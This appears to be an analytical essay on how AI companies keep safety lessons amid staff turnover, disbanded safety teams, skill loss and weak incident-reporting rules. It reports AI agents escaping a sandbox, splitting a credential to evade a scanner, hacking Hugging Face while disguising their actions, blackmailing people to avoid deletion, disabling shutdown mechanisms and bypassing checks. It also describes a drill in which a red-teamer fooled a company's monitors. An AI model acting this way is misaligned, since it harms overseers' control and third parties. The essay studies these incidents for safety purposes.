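Suppose an AI company loses 20 percent of its staff each year and doubles its headcount. Of 1,000 people who were there during an incident, 640 remain two years later, in a company of 4,000. Only 16 percent of the staff were present. The general formula is

share present = ((1 − a) / g)^t

where a is the share of staff who leave each year, g is the factor by which headcount grows each year, and t is the number of years since the incident. With 20 percent turnover, the shares are:

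| Headcount each year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| Grows by half | 53% | 28% | 15% |
| Doubles | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Triples | 27% | 7% | 2% |

Growth does most of the damage. If nobody left at all, doubling would still reduce the share to 25 percent after two years.

OpenAI has at times grown faster than this. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, wrote that the company grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his year there. By the end of that year, he had been there longer than about 70 percent of his colleagues. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks people's careers, estimated in 2025 that 67 percent of OpenAI's recruits and 80 percent of Anthropic's were still there after two years. Those figures imply that about 18 and 11 percent left each year, so 20 percent is slightly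 pessimistic.

The table shows how thinly experience is spread across a company, not how much the company has forgotten. The 640 people who remember the incident are enough if newcomers know whom to ask. In the forgetting model for shipyards, fast-growing output would outweigh most of the losses, but training more AI models doesn't give people practice at handling an emergency they never saw.

Growth also strains apprenticeship. After doubling in size in a year, the company has 800 people who have worked there for at least a year and 1,200 newcomers, or three newcomers for every two experienced people. Without growth, it would have one newcomer for every four experienced people. With so many newcomers, nearly everyone with a year's experience would have to teach, whether or not they were good at it. Recruits from competitors need less teaching and may bring useful lessons with them.

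### OpenAI's safety teams

A team can preserve a lesson after members leave, but only while the team exists. Since 2024, OpenAI has broken up three teams concerned with the effects of advanced AI. The Financial Times reported a fourth case, which OpenAI denies.

OpenAI's superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company ended it in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when both its leaders left. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024). Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns (Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024)).

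The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the world was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people. The team ended in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Quartz reported that its economic researchers moved to the chief economist's group and the others to various teams. According to NBC DFW, a spokesperson said OpenAI fully supported Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry.

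In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. It moved the seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist" (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). By August Achiam and the company's head of safety had both left, according to the Chinese news report *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (IT之家, 2026).

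OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk, but they disagree about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team.

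Companies that spread safety staff across the organisation, including Google and Meta, argue that safety work should happen everywhere rather than in one isolated group. Critics answer that a separate team is better at getting resources and a say in decisions. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to each argument. People close to the evaluations were the first to see agents exchanging messages, but nobody connected this with the later break-in. A reorganisation does least harm if a named person takes over each duty, along with the authority to stop a release. OpenAI has named the person now in charge of the Preparedness work, but in its public statements about the earlier teams it mostly said where people went, not who took over each task.

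Staff departures make this harder. A former OpenAI researcher estimated that by August 2024 around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left within a few months (Fortune, 2024). Those who stay also need to feel able to speak up. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who said in an open letter that their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The dismissals may have been justified, but colleagues don't know all the facts of the case when they decide whether to report a worrying transcript.

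### How long reliable habits take to build

Two of the dissolved teams lasted less than two years, which is little time to change how a company works. In the early 2020s, some people who were worried about AI risk urged AI companies to start adopting the habits of high-reliability organisations immediately, because the change takes years. One of their examples was a group of Iowa hospitals that reported that serious harm to patients had fallen to zero after about nine years of new training, reporting and management.

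The hospitals measured their own progress using a vague definition of harm, so their figure of zero is doubtful. But nuclear power also suggests that progress takes a long time, since operators at Peach Bottom were still sleeping on duty eight years after the Three Mile Island accident.

Sceptics objected that hospitals and aircraft carriers repeat similar operations and usually find out quickly when something has gone wrong, while AI research keeps changing. Copied checklists could make people feel safe without reducing the risk. The incidents of 2026 suggest that at least some of the older habits apply to AI research. It would have helped to tell decision-makers what responders knew and to check that sealed environments were sealed, and neither practice depends on the work being repetitive.

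AI companies have written policies on dangerous capabilities since 2023, and after the 2026 incidents they changed some of their rules within weeks. It will take longer to find out whether staff follow the new rules on a busy night, particularly if most of them joined after the incidents.

### Fellowships as apprenticeships

Many people enter AI safety through mentored fellowships, which are the field's closest equivalent to an apprenticeship. MATS, a programme founded in late 2021, had supported more than 400 researchers by the end of 2025. It pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for about three months, and some fellows continue for longer. MATS rejects most applicants. Mentors help choose their own fellows, often by setting a research task, so they see a sample of the work before committing their time.

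In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 78 percent of those who replied were working on AI safety. Only 46 percent replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the others worked in the field, to 90 percent, if all of them did. The survey also cannot show how much the mentoring helped, because people who win a place against strong competition might have found such work anyway.

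Anthropic runs its own fellowship, in which outsiders spend several months on a safety project with a mentor from its staff. The company reports that more than 40 percent of the first group later joined full-time and that over 80 percent produced a paper. The fellowship is partly a long job interview, and a much better one than the brief assessments that misled Kahneman in the Israeli army, because mentors watch fellows do the kind of work they would be hired for.

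Fellows learn research by doing it, but mostly with open models and publicly available tools. So they can become good at designing experiments without taking part in a large training run or deciding whether to stop one. Like the trainee butchers in the wrapping room, they may be close to some of the work they need to learn without seeing it done. A company would have to teach them that work after hiring them, for example by pairing them with experienced responders.

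### Learning while AI does the work

AI companies are also giving AI many of the tasks on which newcomers used to learn. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. A senior researcher who can give an experiment to an agent needs a junior colleague less, much as a surgeon operating from a robot's console no longer needs a resident's hands-on help.

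Chan and colleagues think that using AI agents for research work could weaken or strengthen human oversight. Researchers may lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to spot errors, and agents can produce work faster than anyone can review it. But researchers could spend the time they save on oversight, and agents leave much fuller records than people do. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track how researchers divide their time, and look back at past work to see how well reviewers did.

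The best evidence on learning comes from a randomised study that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in 2026. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave some of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assistant group scored 0.74 standard deviations lower, a gap slightly larger than the average gain Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found from debriefs. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the assistant also did not save a significant amount of time.

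How developers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it questions and worked to understand the answers kept more of what they learned than those who let it write the code. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the developers chose how to use it, so those who delegated may have been less skilled or less interested to begin with.

Larger trials by Liu and colleagues, which the same review summarises, included 1,222 participants. AI help improved their immediate performance but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Some of the loss in other studies may come from spending less time on the work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI finished in 16 minutes on average, compared with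 24 for those without it. Immediately afterwards, 48 percent of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85 percent of the others.

These are short experiments on people learning something new, so they don't show whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. The Polish colonoscopy study raised that possibility but didn't settle it. Writing code unaided may matter less once agents write nearly all of it, but reviewing their code still matters, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap on questions about finding errors. A company could ask newcomers to attempt some problems themselves and to request hints before solutions. This would slow them down somewhat, but it follows the pattern that did the least harm in the larger trials.

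### Judging which research is worth doing

If newcomers learn less, companies may hope that models can supply the missing judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Baig was an Anthropic fellow, and the other two work there. A model wrote the proposals. Researchers in groups of four scored them separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

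The researchers' estimated rate of agreement was 53 percent before discussion. After discussion, it was 68 percent, counting only strong preferences. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two people in the other pair, so the increase cannot simply reflect partners giving in to each other. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. An apprentice who hears such a discussion learns the reasons for a judgement as well as the judgement itself.

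For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25, and the researchers tested many models, so even the best score could partly be luck. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, the differences between models may also be largely luck.

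The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a test of whether models anticipate the research that people later choose to do, offers some evidence against that possibility. Experts who did not know the source of each idea judged AI proposals that matched no later human work to be less feasible than human papers that matched no AI proposal. But the human ideas had already become finished papers, which gave them an advantage.

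Models do much better when they can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents developed ways to reduce faults such as deception in small models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours to describe each idea on a web form, so they could not improve it through repeated experiments as they normally would. A company could still reasonably let agents search for ways to fix a well-defined fault while people decide which faults matter.

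### Models as institutional memory

A model could also preserve a company's experience. Developers can give it every post-mortem the company has written, run a copy for each team and keep using it after the staff involved have left. Transcripts of agents' work add a kind of record that the makers of Fogbank never kept. But staff cannot give a model what they never wrote down, and a transcript does not record why a responder let the agent continue.

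Companies also replace their models often, and a new model does not automatically inherit what its predecessor could do. Developers have to include past lessons in its training or supply the documents that record them when someone uses it. Supplying documents is easier but shares a weakness of lessons databases, because someone must decide which of thousands of documents the model needs.

A company can also turn an incident into a test for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident, designed to check whether the company's next model stayed within limits. Like a SUBSAFE certificate, such a test can work even when the people running it have never heard of the incident. However, it preserves only the lesson about the model and cannot check whether staff would pass on a warning. Developers who train a model repeatedly against one test may also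 teach it to pass without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

A later version can also be worse at something an earlier one did well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, a problem that had seemed solved. This is one commentator's impression, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the new models needed more work to make them "nice to work with". Running old tests on every new model would catch some of these losses, but only in abilities that someone had thought to test.

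## Whether AI development can rely on learning from failure

OpenAI's approach to safety is to release models gradually, see what goes wrong and fix it before the next release. This can work only if the failures are survivable and people notice them and correctly understand why they happened. The lessons must also still apply to the next model, and reach other companies before those companies have the same failures.

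### Surviving the failure

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument against the first premise in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the website of MIRI, a research institute he co-founded. He argues that alignment, or getting an AI system to act as its developers intend, must work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would survive a failure on that try to learn from it. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem in a hundred years if they could try again after each failure.

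He also doubts that earlier failures will teach enough. A problem may not appear in a less capable system, or may return after a first fix has suppressed it. He expects one problem to be a system that behaves well to deceive its developers. If that problem appears about midway through the sequence of problems, about half of the others will appear only after it, when good behaviour is no longer evidence that a system is safe.

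Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn from failures before then. They can study deception in weaker systems, and if they solve it, they can study the problems that come later. He also expects developers to keep training systems as they gradually become more capable, so alignment methods would not have to keep working through one enormous jump. He worries more about institutions, because a company can build a valuable product without solving alignment, and its failures therefore may not force it to solve the problem in time.

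The incidents of summer 2026 fit Christiano's view. Researchers learned a great deal from them about how models cheat, but OpenAI had kept its evaluations running after staff saw agents breaking the rules. They do not refute Yudkowsky, whose claim is about far more capable systems.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, so it treated GPT-2, an early language model, with unusual caution. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and therefore thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post inclined the company to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI does allow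 for exceptions, such as limiting a dangerous model to trusted users.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, gives a more detailed example. Staff had been trying out a model that can work alone for very long periods. They told it to post some results only to an internal chat service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published them on a public website. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces later.

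OpenAI paused access, turned these failures into tests, and added a monitor that examines a whole run instead of one action at a time. When it replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is a good example of learning from a survivable failure. But OpenAI published this account on the same day it recognised its part in the Hugging Face attack, a worse failure that had meanwhile developed in another part of the company.

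In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside reviewers of that attack, called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last. A warning shot is an AI incident that does limited harm but shows that much worse is possible. Cotra thought that within six months, agents would probably be able to set up a lasting "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. She warned that agents might hide the next serious failure, or companies might play it down, but she did not predict that it would be fatal.

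METR had reached a less alarming conclusion about the agents of February and March in its *Progress Report* (2026). METR judged that they could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months. Cotra's six-month forecast runs to late February 2027, so it is too early to judge.

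A record of past AI failures cannot show whether future ones will be survivable, because anyone able to count the past failures has survived all of them. This would be true whether the risk had been small or large.

### Telling misalignment from a mistake

Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program run faster, the company could add a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, calls telling these cases apart "model forensics". The post defines a harmful act as misalignment if the model knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm.

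The post lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86 percent of runs when it faced deletion, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers then removed an instruction for the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the rate fell to 18 percent. In another, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped disabling it once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems.

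The ten cases do not show how often alarming behaviour is innocent, because they were chosen to support the post's argument. Some of the explanations are also generous. One is that Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed the risks. If the model knew the user would object, its behaviour was misaligned under the post's own definition. By contrast, Anthropic's investigation of its summer incidents started with an innocent explanation and ended with a finding of recklessness.

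The post describes one investigation step by step. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic check to some software and save the change. The software already contained many errors, so the check blocked the model from saving. The model could either fix every error or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13 percent of runs, and often wrote in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

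The researchers first tested whether this was laziness. When they reduced the number of errors, the model took the shortcut less often, as a lazy model would. When they described the situation as someone else's, it never advised leaving the errors alone, so it had not misunderstood the task. They then looked for signs of a cover-up by letting the model choose how much of its work to send for review. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking the shortcut. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

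For this kind of investigation, the company must save the transcript and the files the model was working on, and imitate any outside services the model used, so that investigators can replay the incident with one detail changed. That would be hard for the Hugging Face attack, which involved hundreds of agents and another company's live systems. Investigators also need to read the model's reasoning to know which explanations to test. According to the post, the approach should work on powerful models but not on systems far more intelligent than people.

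Even a correct finding of misalignment may not convince anyone. Past alarms have often had innocent explanations, so people have good reason to be sceptical. A company also has a financial reason to prefer the explanation with the cheaper remedy. It could reduce this temptation by deciding before an investigation which results would count as misalignment.

### Lessons that outlast a model

A lesson about an aircraft or a reactor can stay useful for decades. Boeing still builds versions of the 737, which first flew in 1967, and American reactors get initial licences for 40 years. AI models change much faster. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, in late June 2026, and by mid-September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. If an investigation took as long as a typical air-accident inquiry, its final report could describe a model that hardly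 anyone still used. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

How long a lesson lasts depends on what it is about:

| Lesson from 2026 | What it concerns | Does it apply to the next model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the people leading a response everything the responders know | The organisation | Yes |
| Confirm that a sealed test environment is sealed | The evaluation | Yes |
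| Check training tasks for ways to cheat | The training method | Yes, while companies use similar methods |
| Monitor whole runs as well as single actions | Monitoring | Probably, but a new model may find other ways around the monitor |
| Long-running models forget their instructions | One group of models | Only a new test can tell |
| Mythos 5 carries on despite signs that its target is real | One model | Only a new test can tell |

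Lessons stay useful longest when they depend least on how a particular model behaves. Most of the failures that let the July attack happen had little to do with a particular model's behavior, which supports the case for learning from experience. But a fast-growing company can soon forget what it has learned about how it works.

Replacing models quickly also has an advantage, because improvements reach customers sooner. An airline has to repair its aircraft one by one, whereas an AI company can deliver an improved model to all its customers at once, although a new fault can spread just as quickly.

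### What companies must report, and to whom

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this causes death or injury;
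- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

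*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act leaves out near misses because it defines serious incidents by the harm they cause. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline |
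|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | The same deadlines, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

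New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use California's definition of a critical safety incident, although New York allows only 72 hours to report one.

The Hugging Face attack arguably fell outside all three state laws. It hurt nobody, so only the rule on deception could apply, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. In July they thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The outside review later found that some agents had disguised their actions, which makes deception easier to establish. But the incident would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought was the hardest condition to meet. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, has called it a mistake that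 the law did not cover the attack. Anthropic's four incidents also caused no known deaths or injuries, so the same reading would probably exclude them.

Even a duty to report might not have helped in time. If what responders saw on 27 June had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until 12 July to report it, the day after agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The report would have gone to a state office that keeps such reports out of public records. California may share them with its legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but SB 53 does not require it to warn other AI companies. The state's first anonymous summary of these reports is due in January 2027. Anthropic could act quickly on OpenAI's disclosure only because it was public.

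Relying on companies to volunteer such information has a weakness, because those that disclose the most also attract the most scrutiny, as Arnold and Llerena note. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October. In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the attack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). The lawsuit may bring out documents that OpenAI would not have published, but it also gives other companies a reason to disclose less in the future.

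OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report any incident that would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, even if it did no harm. A company could send a short notice first and the details after dealing with the incident. Their rule would have covered the July attack and probably the earlier warnings inside OpenAI.

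### What the incident collections hold

Several public trackers record AI incidents, but they define "incident" differently. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covers only actual harm and finds its cases in the news media. A rise in either count could therefore mean more incidents or more press interest. Nobody has settled whether a single fault that harms thousands of users counts as one incident or thousands.

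METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more useful for understanding how agents misbehave. METR collected its 44 cases for a May 2026 report on the risks from advanced AI, and in each one an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its permitted role and deceived someone, and in five its deception could have gone undetected on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

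| Where METR found the cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Its own tests of models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

These numbers don't measure how often agents misbehave, because METR had no count of all the incidents or of all the runs in which one could have happened. It chose the 18 cases from its own tests because they were interesting, after finding more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. The difference between Anthropic's 21 cases and OpenAI's three mostly reflects how much detail each company had published. METR also cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

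The absence of a catastrophe among the 44 incidents in the collection is not very reassuring either. Even if they were a fair sample, the chance of a catastrophe in each incident could still be nearly 7 percent.

### Drills, deliberately flawed models and near misses

AI companies can get some of the experience they need without waiting for a real failure. In one drill, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, the equivalent of a model's written reasoning. The drill therefore showed how much the monitoring depends on readable reasoning.

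That drill tested software, but a company could also test its staff by planting a realistic alert during a night shift and checking whether the responders stop the run and whether the right facts reach the person in charge. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be a natural one to test this way, because staff will otherwise get little practice with real emergencies.

Researchers can also build a model with a known flaw and see whether investigators find it. The Alignment Forum post describes a version with two models that send money to the same wrong address, which differs from a friend's address by one letter. One model has a secret instruction to do so. The other is trying to repay the friend, but researchers have changed the address in everything it reads. A good investigation should conclude that only the first model misdirected the money deliberately. Because the researchers know the answer,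 they can measure how often investigators are wrong, which is impossible with most real incidents.

Yudkowsky accepts that producing problems early can help, but only if researchers predict the right problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on more dangerous systems. Researchers can reproduce a problem in a deliberately flawed model even if they predicted the wrong problem and their solution won't work on more dangerous systems. METR considered experiments with such models in its risk assessment, but gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. Flawed models are better for training investigators than for estimating how real models will behave.

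Near misses in real use avoid this problem because nobody has to imagine them. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI, unlike aviation, has no widely used system for reporting them. Copying aviation's system would be difficult. A pilot's report can be anonymous among thousands of others, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so readers could often guess which company had reported an unusual incident. Companies did share two cases anonymously with METR, which suggests that a trusted intermediary can still collect some reports.

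OpenAI's improvised message board was a near miss of this kind. A short report in late May 2026 would have given other companies more than six weeks before the Hugging Face attack to check whether their own agents were doing the same. To write the report, someone at OpenAI would also have had to record what the agents had done, and the leaders who dealt with the break-in on 5 July might then have known about it.
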